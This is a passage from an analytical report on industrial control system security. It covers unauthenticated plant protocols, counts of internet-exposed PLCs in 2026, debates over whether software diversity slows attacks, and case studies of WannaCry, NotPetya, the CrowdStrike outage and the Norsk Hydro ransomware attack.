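Tenable, which sells software for finding vulnerabilities, attributes the five years between the flaw's disclosure and its confirmed exploitation to the difficulty of patching plants. That is a strange explanation, because the flaw has no patch. Attackers may have had easier methods, or they may have used the flaw earlier without anyone noticing. It is also unclear how much the flaw mattered in 2026. Tenable links it to the Iranian-affiliated campaign, but the government's advisory on that campaign describes only misuse of the suppliers' own software and names no specific flaw.

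### Equipment that obeys any sender

The designers of Modbus and similar protocols had reasons to leave out authentication, the check on who sent a message. When Modbus appeared, a controller typically exchanged messages over a dedicated cable with a few devices in the same plant, and anyone who could send a command was presumably already inside the building. Early controllers also had little computing power to spare for cryptography. Makers later sent the same messages over ordinary computer networks, where the sender could be much further away.

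Newer versions of several protocols do check the sender, but both devices must support the check. If an old pump controller doesn't, newer equipment can't use the check when communicating with it. The plant then has to replace the controller, put a protective device in front of it or keep accepting unchecked messages.

Gonzalez and colleagues analysed 988 US government advisories, published between 2010 and 2018, on the products of 277 suppliers, and traced 62.86 percent to a design-level cause. They concluded that this was mainly because suppliers gave little thought to security and assumed customers would use the products on a protected network. Their definition of a design weakness is broad, however. The most common type was a failure to check incoming data properly, which a supplier can often patch, so the share that could not be patched was well below 63 percent. Wetzels and colleagues,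 who took products apart instead of reading advisories, give better evidence that missing authentication is widespread.

In the July 2026 attacks on American water utilities, intruders changed the network addresses and passwords of two series of Rockwell controllers, MicroLogix 1100 and 1400, and operators lost the ability to monitor and control them, according to the FBI (2026). Forescout judged that anyone who could reach the controllers could have done this without exploiting a vulnerability, The Hacker News reports in *Over 4,400 Rockwell PLCs Exposed Online, 22 Found in Water Attack Cities* (2026). A fully patched controller would therefore have been open to the same attack if its owner had left it exposed.

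### How many controllers are on the internet?

On 7 April 2026 the scanning company Censys counted 5,219 internet addresses whose responses identified them as Rockwell equipment, 3,891 of them in the United States. Censys' *Iranian-Affiliated APT Targeting of Rockwell/Allen-Bradley PLCs* (2026) notes that many were MicroLogix 1400 controllers, which Rockwell no longer sells and only partly supports. Anyone can query these controllers for their model and firmware version, so an attacker can sort them by platform before trying to break in.

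Censys repeated the count after the July attacks, adding Siemens and Schneider, in *CISA Alert* (2026). In *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*, a study for the security firm Flare, Cheek (2026) compared the American counts with a new one and tried to explain why they differed.

| Date in 2026 | Counted by | Equipment | World | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Censys | Rockwell | 5,219 | 3,891 |
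| 30 July | Censys | Rockwell | 4,148 | 2,945 |
| July to August | Cheek | Rockwell, without known decoys | – | 1,512 |
| 3 August | Forescout | Rockwell | 4,407 | 2,844 |
| 30 July | Censys | Siemens S7-1200 | 4,117 | – |
| 30 July | Censys | Schneider, all products | 2,072 | – |

One site can have several addresses. Cheek examined 434 American addresses and merged those that were nearly adjacent, which left 285 probable installations. In one case, 19 neighbouring addresses with identical software seemed to belong to a single site. Some "controllers" were decoys that researchers set up to observe attackers. Cheek found 42 with the same serial number, all running on rented cloud servers.

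Other errors make the counts too low. Cheek's search found 1,512 controllers at one moment but 2,810 over a month, because many drop off the internet and return. An owner who checks on a single day may therefore wrongly conclude that nothing is exposed. For the same reason, the fall between April and July may mean that owners disconnected their equipment, or only that more links happened to be down. The usual scans also miss some of Rockwell's oldest controllers, which use an earlier protocol. Cheek looked for these separately and found 41 in the United States, 34 of which were missing from the main data.

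Cheek estimates that 1,600 to 2,100 American installations with Rockwell equipment are reachable at any one time, allowing for several addresses per site. Tenable puts the number of water systems in the United States at 150,000 to 170,000. Even if every installation belonged to a different water system, only about 1 percent of systems would be exposed. The comparison leaves out other brands, and many small systems may have no PLC at all. Still, direct exposure seems to be the exception, and a few thousand exposed controllers are better evidence of many careless connections than of conditions at a typical plant.

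### Connections that owners overlook

A pump station at the edge of a town may have no broadband line, so a contractor installs a cellular modem that lets staff check the pump remotely. The station is then on the internet, although it isn't on the utility's network plan. In July, mobile carriers connected 59 percent of the exposed Rockwell addresses. The Siemens controllers follow a similar pattern in Europe. Greece, Spain, Italy and Austria had 86 percent of those that Censys found, and in each country the leading mobile carrier connected most of them.

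CISA warned after the attacks that operators, suppliers or contractors may have installed modems without documenting them, and that routine security scans may not cover them. In the Censys data that Cheek examined, more than a third of the addresses belonged to two common makes of modem, with the controller connected behind the modem. An owner who secures only the controller may leave the modem open. Cheek suspects that many owners don't know these connections exist, but this remains a plausible guess because scans rarely show who owns the equipment.

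Remote-access software creates connections too. Tenable reports that many small water utilities use consumer products such as TeamViewer and AnyDesk, which let someone operate a PC from elsewhere. Of the addresses Censys found in April, 453 also offered a screen-sharing service, which could give an intruder the operator's view of the process. Contractors often bring their own tools. In 2024 the industrial security firm Claroty found that 55 percent of the organisations it examined had at least four remote-access tools in their plants.

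Internet connections from plant networks are more common than equipment exposed directly to the internet, and much harder to count from outside. CyberX found that the industrial network connected directly to the internet at 27 percent of its sites. Malware on a plant PC at those sites might be able to send data out or receive instructions, though outsiders may not have been able to reach the controllers at every one. The other sites weren't necessarily isolated, since many would have been linked to an office network that was online.

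Some links last only an hour at a time. A service engineer may connect the same laptop to machines at one factory on Monday and at another on Tuesday. Nine of the 47 respondents in the Japanese survey collected production data on memory cards or similar storage in the equipment. Someone may then carry the card to a PC and back, creating a link that no network diagram will show.

### What isolation protects

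To reach a hundred isolated machines, an attacker must visit each one or infect something that will be connected to them all, such as a laptop. An isolated machine may also keep working while the company's other computers are down, if the staff have the drawings and orders they need.

Most of the Italian machine tools were at least loosely of this kind. Only 5.6 percent belonged to digitally interconnected systems in 2019, up from 2.5 percent in 2014. Another 12.6 percent were in automated production lines, whose machines exchange parts or tools. And 46 percent had no numerical control, so many probably had little or no software to attack. But some numerically controlled machines outside these systems may have had a modem or received programs from a connected PC, and Ucimu didn't ask about either.

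None of these surveys measures how much output the isolated machines produce. If each digitally interconnected machine made ten times as much as any other, the 5.6 percent would account for 37 percent of output. If the machines in automated lines were just as productive and also depended on a network, the connected share would rise to 69 percent. The factor of ten is an assumption, but a large share of machining could plausibly continue through a purely remote attack. The same would not be true of a refinery or a power station, where a central control system coordinates nearly everything.

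Isolation probably protects a shrinking share of output. VareseNews reported that large firms were investing most in new machines, many of them digital and interconnected. Its report suggests that some owners keep their oldest equipment for marginal jobs, although others still depend on it for important work.

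## When does variety slow an attack?

Connected plants can't count on isolation, but most have a variety of equipment, planned or not. How much that variety protects them depends on what the attacker wants and how the different machines are arranged. Security specialists worked out much of the reasoning in the 2000s, while arguing about Windows on office computers.

### The case against a single operating system

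In 2003 Geer and colleagues described two ways a computer attack could harm a whole society. It could hit something unique and indispensable, such as an airport's flight-control computers, or it could spread by itself from machine to machine until very large numbers had failed. A government can guard a few unique targets with money and skilled staff, but it can't guard millions of ordinary computers that way, and Windows then had 94 percent of American consumer sales. Geer and colleagues therefore proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry.

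Scott Charney of Microsoft objected to the comparison with crops because virus writers, unlike blights, have intentions. Geer (2004), in *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*, replied that intelligence only speeds up a process of selection that also occurs in nature. This explains why new attacks keep appearing, but it doesn't account for an attacker who writes a second exploit for the half of the targets that run something else. The Nimda worm of 2001 could already enter through any of five vulnerabilities.

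### The critics

Marcus Ranum, who designed some early firewalls, denied that a monoculture existed. He argued that two Windows computers differ in their settings, patches, firewall rules and antivirus software, so an attack that works on one may fail on the other. Geer answered that a monoculture exists once the share of machines with a common vulnerability rises above some critical level, even if the machines aren't identical, and that people may recognise this level only after they have passed it.

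Bruce Schneier signed the 2003 paper but later accepted much of the criticism of it. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he noted that the Storm worm infected between one and ten million computers out of more than a billion possible victims, at most about 1 percent. Storm is an imperfect example of how variety slows an attack, because it spread mainly by persuading people to open email attachments, and their caution limited it too. Ranum and Geer could still both be right about it, since the computers differed enough to keep the share low, but up to ten million infections still did a lot of damage.

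Variety also costs money. Dave Aucsmith, who worked on security at Microsoft, pointed out in an exchange with Geer that airlines standardise their aircraft to save money, rather than buying many types in case a design defect grounds one (Geer and Aucsmith, *Monoculture*, 2003). The comparison also partly supports Geer. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX worldwide in 2019, and an airline that had no other aircraft would have had to stop flying. Schneier's version of the objection is harder to answer. He argues that experts who look after one operating system may keep it more secure than less expert staff can keep two.

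Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, simulated an office network of 2,003 computers. When they gave half the computers a second operating system whose components were twice as likely to have a flaw as those of the first, the share of applications that the attacker took over rose from 36.9 to 45.1 percent. Adding a browser with half as many flaws as the existing one lowered the share slightly, from 40.8 to 38.9 percent.

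When Chen and colleagues simulated an attacker who already had an exploit for every flaw in the network, variety couldn't create any extra work for the attacker, so only the average quality of the software affected the result. More variety did improve security when there were some flaws the attacker couldn't exploit. The simulations are a reason not to add poor software just for the sake of difference, but they don't show that variety is useless.

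Products from different makers can share a weakness if it is in the protocol itself. Two makers can write their Modbus software independently, and both products will still obey any sender. Geer rejected the idea that a protocol can be a monoculture, because different companies can write separate programs that exchange the same messages, and a bug in one program need not be in the others. That argument is reasonable for most internet protocols, but the disagreement matters more for plants than it did for offices.

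### The share at which an infection spreads

Geer took the idea of a critical level from epidemiology, and a simple formula makes it exact. Suppose each infected machine contacts c others before somebody cleans or disconnects it, and a share v of all machines has the flaw. On average it infects

R = c × v

new machines. The infection grows if R is above one and dies out if R is below one. With 8 contacts and half the machines vulnerable, R is 4, and a single infection leads to about a thousand new ones in the fifth round. With 8 contacts and a tenth of the machines vulnerable, R is 0.8, and an average outbreak ends after five machines. The critical share is one in eight, or 12.5 percent.

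The limit that Geer and colleagues proposed looks weak by this measure. At 8 contacts per computer, an operating system on half the computers is at four times the threshold. The limit would protect the other half from that infection, which is worthwhile, but it wouldn't stop the spread.

Some worms contact far more than eight machines because they try internet addresses at random. To stop a worm that makes 1,000 contacts, the vulnerable share would have to be below 0.1 percent, and no widely sold product is that rare. Reducing the number of contacts is usually easier. A firewall that cuts them from 8 to 2 lowers R as much as cutting the vulnerable share from 50 to 12.5 percent. Variety and network separation can therefore partly replace each other, so a plant with good firewalls needs less variety to stop a worm.

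The formula also assumes that vulnerable machines are scattered evenly, which is seldom true. A version of Windows may be rare nationally but run on every PC in one factory. For a worm inside that factory, the share of vulnerable machines is close to 100 percent.

Gorman, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *A Predator Prey Approach to Diversity Based Defenses in Heterogeneous Networks*, studied how the position of vulnerable machines in a network affects the damage from an attack. They simulated a network of 12,000 machines in which a few had very many connections, as on the internet. They made 1 percent of the machines vulnerable, let an attack destroy them and counted how many others were cut off, then repeated this with 2 percent, 3 percent and so on. The network broke up suddenly at 43 percent when they chose the vulnerable machines at random, and at around 17 percent when they started with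 the best-connected ones.

Gorman and colleagues warned readers not to treat these as hard numbers. Geer was less careful in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, which estimated that 30 percent of the laptops at security conferences were Macs and 35 percent ran Linux, cited the 43 percent figure, and concluded that an attack had almost no chance of cascading among them. The finding that a machine's position in the network matters is probably more reliable. In a plant, the best-connected machines are usually the Windows PCs, however varied the PLCs are.

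Variety could also slow an attacker who has to guess what a target runs. Kletnieks (2004), in *Diversity as defense*, estimated that someone with a Windows exploit had an 86 percent chance of hitting a vulnerable machine without checking first. If ten products each had a tenth of the market, the same blind attempt would fail nine times in ten, and every failure would give the defender a chance to notice. Kletnieks added that this requires at least some effort to hide what the machines are, but many exposed controllers report their model and firmware version to anyone who queries them.

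Owners are unlikely to bring the shares down to a safe level by themselves. In *Software diversity*, Neti, Somayaji and Locasto (2012) measured how varied desktop computers were in 2011, when Windows had a 91 percent share and two other operating systems had 6 and 3 percent. By one of their measures, which corresponds to the Herfindahl index, those three systems provided only as much variety as 1.2 systems with equal shares.

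They then treated the choice of software as a game. Two owners share a flawed product, and each can keep it or pay to switch. Sharing a flaw costs each of them c₂, and switching costs c_w. If both follow the same strategy and neither can do better by changing it, each stays with probability

(c₂ + c_w) / 2c₂

When switching costs half as much as the harm from sharing, each owner has a 75 percent chance of not switching. If switching costs more than the harm, nobody switches. Replacing working controllers is usually expensive, so the variety in plants probably comes much more from decades of separate purchases than from deliberate choices to be different.

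### Is one breach enough?

Schneier's most serious objection was that an intruder can attack a mixed network through any of its components, so the network is roughly as secure as the weakest one. Halvar Flake, who wrote exploits for a living, had made the same point earlier. If a company keeps copies of a secret on computers with several operating systems, a thief needs an exploit for only one of them. *Thoughts on Monoculture* (2005) replies that several operating systems are better than one when the company wants at least one copy to survive a worm that wipes the disks.

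Variety can make an attacker more likely to breach at least one system but less likely to breach them all. Suppose five systems are all different, and an attacker can breach each with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The attacker then has a 41 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of breaching at least one and a 0.001 percent chance (0.1⁵) of breaching all five. If the five are identical and an exploit for one works on all, both chances are 10 percent.

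| The attacker needs to breach | Five different systems | Five identical systems |
|---|---|---|
| at least one | 41% | 10% |
| at least three | 0.9% | 10% |
| all five | 0.001% | 10% |

The attacker breaches half a system on average, with or without variety. Variety replaces rare total losses with frequent small ones.

How many devices an attacker must disable often depends on the physical layout. If five controllers each handle one step of an assembly line, disabling any one stops production, so mixing brands would make the line easier to stop. Mixing brands would make a town's water harder to cut off if any one of five pumps can keep the town supplied, because the attacker would have to disable all five.

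Using two kinds of controller for the pumps can still help even if each is less well maintained. If staff can look after two kinds only half as well as one, the chance of an attacker breaching each controller might rise from 10 to 20 percent. The chance of both being breached would then be 4 percent, still below the 10 percent for a matching pair, but the chance of at least one being breached would be 36 percent.

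Variety within a plant can also have the opposite effect from variety between plants. Suppose there are five plants and five products, each with a fifth of the market. An attacker with an exploit for one product can get into all five plants if every plant uses all five products, but into only one if each plant has standardised on a different product. The market shares, and therefore the Herfindahl index, are the same in both cases. An owner who wants few ways in and a government that wants few plants down at once should both prefer the standardised plants. Real plants, which have added equipment piece by piece, are often closer to the mixed ones.

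That comparison assumes one breach is enough to do harm. If the attacker had to take over every controller in a plant to stop the plant, the exploit would stop one of the standardised plants and none of the mixed ones.

The number of possible entry points matters as well. Geer considered a company in which one infected computer will infect the rest. If the company has y computers and each has a chance x of infection from outside, the chance that the company is infected is

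1 − (1 − x)^y

With 5,000 computers, this reaches 50 percent when x is only about 1 in 7,200, and with 100,000 computers, when x is about 1 in 144,000. A plant has fewer PCs than that, but its modems and contractors' laptops are also ways in.

### The attacker's hours

A worm chooses its victims mechanically, but people carry out many attacks on industry, and they can study their targets and prepare. For them the useful quantity is the total work. Measured in hours, platform effort and site effort become costs that can be added together:

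total cost = the sum of the platform costs + the sum of the site costs

The first sum has one term for each platform, and the second has one for each plant. Suppose there are 1,000 plants and each platform takes 200 hours, or five working weeks, to master. That is more time than Forescout's researchers needed for a simple protocol and less than they needed for a complex system.

| Hours of work at each plant | All plants on one platform | Plants spread over 50 platforms | Increase |
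|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,200 | 12,000 | 445% |
| 10 | 10,200 | 20,000 | 96% |
| 500 | 500,200 | 510,000 | 2% |

The 49 extra platforms add 9,800 hours in every row, about five years' work for one person. When each plant needs only two hours, that makes the whole campaign take more than five times as long. When each plant needs 500 hours, the attacker already faces some 250 years of work, and five more make little difference. With these numbers, 50 platforms take as much work as the sites do when each plant needs ten hours.

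Variety of brand tends to give the most protection against simple attacks, such as crude disruption. If controllers are exposed to the internet and an attacker only wants to lock people out, the work at each site may take only minutes, so dealing with different brands could be a large part of the effort. Brand differences add relatively little to the effort of precise sabotage, because the attacker must also study each plant's process.

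For the same reason, variety of process can matter more than variety of brand. Suppose all 1,000 plants use one platform but differ enough in their tanks, chemistry and alarms that each takes ten more hours to understand. That adds 10,000 hours, slightly more than the 49 extra platforms did, and the total grows with every plant the attacker adds. But if a contractor has built 300 nearly identical pumping stations, an attacker can use what they learn at one on the others, so much of the site work has to be done only once.

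The formula overstates how much variety slows an attack, because it assumes the attacker wants every plant. Suppose one platform runs 400 of the 1,000 plants, and 49 others share the remaining 600. At two hours per plant, an attacker could learn the popular platform and reach its 400 plants in 1,000 hours, or 2.5 hours each. The other plants would take about 18 hours each. Most attackers would stop after the first 400, so variety gives plants on rare platforms a good deal of protection and plants on the popular one almost none.

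It also assumes that work on each platform starts from scratch. Two products that contain the same runtime will take less than 400 hours in total, and engineers who have studied ten controllers will probably understand the eleventh more quickly. On the other hand, a count of hours doesn't reflect the extra time defenders have to discover a longer campaign.

### Do different products fail separately?

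The 0.001 percent chance of losing all five systems assumes that breaches are independent. If the attacker has a 1 percent chance of finding a flaw common to all five, the chance of losing them all rises to about 1 percent, a thousand times higher, even if the overall chance of breaching each one is still 10 percent. Nearly all of that risk comes from the common flaw.

Engineers had hoped that if several teams wrote the same program separately, the versions would contain different mistakes, so a majority vote among them would almost always be right. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in an experiment published in 1986, in which students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a missile-defence problem from one specification. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases. The programs were good, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed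 together in 1,255 cases, far more than independent mistakes would have produced. In some cases, as many as eight failed together.

The students had found the same parts of the problem difficult. Chen and colleagues cite mishandling boundary conditions, the extreme values at which a rule changes, as a typical mistake that programmers share. The experiment concerned wrong answers on random inputs, and most wrong answers are of no use to an attacker. But an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random, and will look for the ones on which several products fail.

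In *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance: Myth or Reality?* (2011), Miguel Garcia and colleagues used about 15 years of records from the US National Vulnerability Database to count the flaws that appeared in more than one of 11 operating systems. Several combinations had few flaws in common, and the team concluded that a system built from different operating systems could tolerate intrusions better.

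In *Scalable Approach to Enhancing ICS Resilience by Network Diversity*, Li, Feng and Hankin (2020) used the same database's records from 1999 to 2016. They defined the similarity of two products as the number of flaws they share divided by the number of different flaws found in either. Windows 8.1 and Windows 10 had a similarity of 0.70, sharing 421 flaws. Debian and Ubuntu, two versions of Linux, had a similarity of 0.21, and Windows 7 shared no recorded flaws with either Linux version. Among browsers, Firefox and SeaMonkey had a similarity of 0.45 because SeaMonkey uses much of Firefox's code.

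Old and new software may share more flaws than these figures show. Li and colleagues found no flaw common to Windows XP and Windows 10. But Microsoft ended normal support for XP in 2014 and released Windows 10 in 2015, so for most of the time both were in use, nobody had much reason to record whether a new flaw also affected XP. In 2017 Microsoft corrected a serious file-sharing flaw in Windows 10 and then issued a patch for the same flaw in XP. A plant that runs both systems probably has less variety than the database indicates.

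Chen and colleagues measured the correlation between flaws in different versions of a program by how many exploits an attacker needs. If N versions each have a flaw, and the attacker needs M different exploits to cover them all, the correlation is 1 − M/N. For ten versions, it is 0 when each needs its own exploit and 0.9 when a single exploit works on all ten. In their simulations, the attacker needed fewer exploits as the correlation rose, and the number fell faster at high correlations.

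### A simulated plant network

Li and colleagues also tested variety on a model of an industrial network, which they based on an analysis of how the Stuxnet worm could spread through a plant. Stuxnet damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges through their Siemens controllers. The model has 29 computers in several zones, including an office network, a suppliers' support network and the control network. Each computer needs up to three kinds of software: an operating system, a browser and a database.

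A small example shows why similarity between products matters. An intruder has to cross a network of eight computers on which two products alternate. If the products share no flaws, the intruder gets no further than the first computer. If the intruder's exploit has a 50 percent chance of working on the other product too, the chance of reaching the target is about 12.5 percent. If some of the computers also run a second program, and the intruder has a second exploit, the chance rises to about 50 percent.

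For the full model, the researchers wrote a program that chooses software for every computer so that directly connected machines are as different as possible. They then gave an imaginary attacker three unknown exploits, one for each kind of software, and calculated the attacker's chance of getting from an office computer to a server that controls the PLCs. With the same software wherever possible, the chance was about 1 percent. A random mix reduced it to 0.27 percent, and the best arrangement to 0.09 percent. They also gave each network a diversity score, on which 1 means that similarity gives the attacker no help. The uniform network scored 0.07, the random mix 0.27 and the best arrangement 0.81.

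The difference between the last two scores matters for existing plants, because nobody arranged their equipment to keep similar machines apart. Their accumulated mix is probably closer to the random one, with perhaps a third of the benefit.

In another test, Li and colleagues simulated an attacker who always picks the exploit most likely to work. They ran each case 1,000 times and averaged the number of time steps the attacker took to reach the target.

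| Where the attacker starts | Uniform software | Best mix | Best mix, some software fixed | Same, unsuitable combinations excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office computer c1 | 14.3 | 45.3 | 28.0 | 14.5 |
| Office computer c4 | 12.7 | 37.6 | 16.8 | 15.8 |
| Client workstation e3 | 19.3 | 52.7 | 44.4 | 45.1 |
| Remote workstation r4 | 18.9 | 52.5 | 48.5 | 46.3 |
| Supplier's computer v1 | 15.9 | 24.1 | 15.2 | 14.7 |

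The best mix made the attack take between 1.5 and 3.2 times as long. But it put Internet Explorer 10 on Linux computers, and Microsoft never made a Linux version. The last column excludes such pairings and lets four computers keep software that company policy requires, so it is a better guide to what an owner could do. In that column, the attack still took more than twice as long when it started from the client and remote workstations. The gain almost disappeared when it started from one office computer, and the mixed network fell slightly faster than the uniform one when it started from the supplier's computer. Li and colleagues describe the uniform network as the weakest. Their own figures for the supplier's computer contradict this, although the difference is small and they give no margin of error.

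In every version, the older computers in the operations and control networks kept the software they had, because the researchers assumed owners couldn't change it. The model also left out differences between PLCs. All the delay therefore came from the newer computers that an intruder passes through on the way in, so someone who carried an infected USB stick straight to a control-room PC would avoid most of it.

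## What happened when widely shared software failed at many companies at once?

Since 2017, three failures of shared Windows software have disrupted production at many companies at once: the WannaCry and NotPetya malware in 2017 and a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike in 2024. A ransomware attack in 2019 also disrupted many plants at a single company, the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro. All four incidents hit ordinary PCs and servers, and none was designed to damage controllers, so they are much better evidence about a Windows monoculture than about a controller monoculture.

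### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017 a worm called WannaCry began locking the files on Windows computers and demanding money to release them. It used a file-sharing flaw for which Microsoft had issued a patch two months earlier, and it could spread without anyone opening an attachment. That evening a researcher at the security firm Kryptos Logic registered an internet address that each new copy of the worm contacted before doing anything else. The address worked as a kill switch, because copies that got an answer stopped. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) estimates that the worm had disrupted a few hundred thousand computers by then, and that it entered another two or three million over the next two weeks without locking their files.

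At first, Renault and Nissan were the only large carmakers to report lost production. *Renault-Nissan resume nearly all production after cyberattack* (Frost and Tajitsu, 2017) reports that output stopped or fell at at least five Renault sites in France, Slovenia, Romania and India, and that the worm disrupted a shift at Nissan's plant in Sunderland, England. By Monday only Renault's Douai plant was still closed, and it was due to reopen on Tuesday. Renault had stopped production itself, disconnecting the sites that reported infections so that they couldn't infect the others.

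Some English hospitals also shut down their own systems. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) counts 34 hospital trusts that WannaCry locked out of their devices and another 46 that reported disruption but no infection, for example because they had turned off their email as a precaution. Counting only the infected trusts would therefore miss more than half of those disrupted.

Volkswagen, Toyota and four other carmakers said their plants were unaffected. They presumably used Windows too, so sharing an operating system with the victims wasn't enough to stop production. Renault said its sites ran several operating systems, but that variety didn't prevent its stoppage. The six unaffected carmakers declined to discuss their security, and they may have patched sooner, had better firewalls or been lucky. Firewalls are a plausible explanation, because the National Audit Office found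 that properly managed ones would have protected health organisations even without the patch.

One of those carmakers, Honda, found WannaCry in several of its plants five weeks later. Its Sayama plant near Tokyo stopped for about two days and lost production of around 1,000 vehicles. According to Silicon UK's *WannaCry Ransomware Attack Forces Shutdown Of Honda Plant*, Honda said its precautions in May had not been enough for the older computers there. The kill switch had been working since May, but only for computers that could reach the internet. An infected plant PC connected to other computers but not to the internet would have kept locking files and infecting others. Honda has not said whether this happened at Sayama.

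Most of the health-service devices that WannaCry infected ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, but their owners had not installed the patch. Early news reports had blamed Windows XP, which was no longer supported. Computerworld's *No, Windows XP didn't fuel WannaCry* cites a count by the antivirus firm Kaspersky in which Windows 7 accounted for 98.4 percent of detections, though the count covers only computers with Kaspersky's software.

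When Kryptos Logic tested the worm, it infected Windows 7 after several attempts. One version of XP was unharmed, and another crashed at random without becoming infected. XP had the same flaw, but the worm's exploit didn't work reliably on it. Being different therefore gave the oldest machines some protection, but a crash still leaves an operator without a screen they need, and whoever wrote the next worm could easily remove the protection by writing a better exploit.

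### The halt at TSMC

TSMC of Taiwan, which makes chips for Apple and many others, had its own outbreak on 3 August 2018. TSMC (2018) said staff made a mistake while installing software for a new production tool, and a virus spread when they connected the tool to the company's network. The chief executive later identified the virus as a variant of WannaCry and ruled out a targeted attack, according to SecurityWeek's *Chip Giant TSMC Says WannaCry Behind Production Halt*. ITPro's *TSMC cyber attack was apparently caused by WannaCry* reports that it reached plants in three Taiwanese cities.

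TSMC had recovered about 80 percent of the affected tools by the afternoon of 5 August, and all production was running again the next day. In its annual report, TSMC put the loss at NT$2,596 million, or US$85 million, and acknowledged that its firewalls had not stopped the virus from spreading.

By then the patch was almost 17 months old. eTeknix's *TSMC Reports Full Recovery From Ransomware Attack* says the infected machines ran unpatched Windows 7. That fits the evidence from the hospitals, but TSMC's own statements don't name the Windows version. A chip factory uses tools from many makers for different jobs, such as printing patterns on silicon and etching them, but that variety could not stop a worm that spread through the Windows computers attached to the tools.

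### NotPetya

NotPetya struck on 27 June 2017, less than seven weeks after WannaCry. It looked like ransomware, but the attackers probably could not have restored the files even for victims who paid. CISA's *Petya Ransomware* (2017) traces it to M.E.Doc, Ukrainian tax software for companies. The attackers had had access to the developer's systems since at least April and sent the malware to customers through the software's update system. The US government attributes the attack to the Russian military.

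About 80 percent of Ukrainian companies used M.E.Doc, according to Reuters (cited in Goldman, 2017, *NotPetya Cyber Attacks Point to a Need for Comprehensive Risk Management*). The threshold formula for worms doesn't apply to the first stage of the attack, because a supplier's update reaches each customer directly rather than passing from one victim to the next. A product used by only 5 percent of companies could have delivered the malware to them just as reliably.

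Once inside a company, NotPetya spread mainly by stealing login details and using them with Windows's own administration tools. It could also exploit the same flaw as WannaCry. Even a company that had installed Microsoft's patch for that flaw on every computer was vulnerable, because the patch did not stop the malware from logging in with an administrator's stolen details. An infected office in Ukraine could endanger a multinational's factories elsewhere. CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*, from a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, places 80 percent of the affected systems in Ukraine but names Merck, Maersk, FedEx and Saint-Gobain among the foreign victims.

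Of the companies that published details, the American drug company Merck had the most serious production losses. A month after the attack, it had largely restored packaging and partly restored formulation, the stage that turns active ingredients into finished medicines, but it was not yet producing any active ingredient in bulk (Merck, 2017). Merck's *2017 Form 10-K*, its annual filing to the US securities regulator, reports $260 million in lost sales that year and $285 million in costs after insurance payments, and predicts another $200 million in lost sales for 2018. The stoppage also contributed to a shortage of the Gardasil 9 vaccine, and Merck borrowed doses from the US government's paediatric stockpile.

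Merck's contract manufacturers were unaffected. They did similar work, presumably with much of the same Windows software, but apparently on separate networks. Their case is therefore better evidence that separate networks protect companies than that variety does.

Mondelēz, which makes Oreo biscuits and Cadbury chocolate, reported that production and sales continued at reduced capacity, although the malware had affected much of its Windows software and its sales, distribution and finance networks (Mondelēz International, 2017). Food & Drink Business' *Mondelez counts the cost of global IT outage* notes that the company had trouble shipping and invoicing goods during the last four days of the quarter. The company estimated that this took 2.3 percentage points off quarterly revenue growth, which works out at about $145 million. For the whole year, Mondelēz International (2018) put the effect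 at 0.4 points, or about $100 million, plus $84 million in extra expenses.

Lost sales and extra costs together came to a little under 2 percent of a year's sales at Merck and about 0.7 percent at Mondelēz. The products probably explain part of the difference, since drug makers have to keep more batch records than biscuit makers. A drug maker has to document each batch before selling it, so losing the computers that hold those records can stop a production line that still works.

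The malware stopped terminals at the Danish shipping company Maersk. The ships could still sail, but a terminal can't do much without the system that records where each container should go. In a quarterly statement reproduced in CILT(UK)'s *A.P. Møller*, Maersk put the financial effect at $250 million to $300 million. The Wall Street Journal's *Maersk Posts Loss After Cyberattack* reports that the company moved 130,000 fewer containers.

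### CrowdStrike's faulty update

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers a defective file for Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. Windows machines that received the file crashed and could not restart normally. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then about 8.5 million machines had failed, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers. Repairs often required someone to visit the machine. CrowdStrike reported on 29 July that about 99 percent of its Windows installations were working again.

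No attacker was choosing targets or adapting to defences, so the line between failed and spared machines was unusually sharp. Macs and Linux computers kept working, as did Windows computers that didn't have Falcon or were off or disconnected during those 78 minutes. Many customers had chosen to run a slightly older version of Falcon so that others would find any faults first. That didn't help them, because the choice applied only to updates of the main program, not to files of this kind.

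Little information is available about factories, and nobody seems to have published a count of affected plants. Business Insider reported that Tesla stopped some production lines in Texas and Nevada and sent workers home, and Elon Musk wrote that day that Tesla had deleted CrowdStrike from all its systems. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) don't run CrowdStrike's Falcon software, so they would have kept working, but a Windows operator screen that ran it could have gone blank. The analytics firm Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies $5.4 billion, more than half of it in health care and banking.

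Old plant computers probably did well in this incident. Some run versions of Windows too old for Falcon, and some owners keep security software off operator PCs because it might interfere with production. Isolated XP machines were safe from the faulty update, but so were Macs and new computers with a rival's security software. By most accounts, Southwest Airlines escaped because it didn't use CrowdStrike, though a popular story credited its use of Windows 3.1, a system from the early 1990s.

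### Norsk Hydro

Norsk Hydro, one of the world's largest aluminium producers, discovered ransomware on its networks in March 2019. The Norwegian authorities said the attackers had also targeted Active Directory, the Windows system that manages accounts and logins across a company. Plants with very different machinery depended on the same login system.

Hydro published production figures for each business area while it was recovering. This is how Norsk Hydro described them on 28 March, nine days after it announced the attack:

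| Business area | What it does | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | generates electricity | normal |
| Bauxite & Alumina | mines and refines the raw material | normal |
| Primary Metal | smelts aluminium | normal, with more manual work |
| Rolled Products | makes sheet and foil | normal, with more manual work |
| Extruded Solutions, three main units | makes shaped profiles and tubes | 80–85% |
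| Extruded Solutions, Building Systems | supplies parts for windows, doors and façades | 40–50% |

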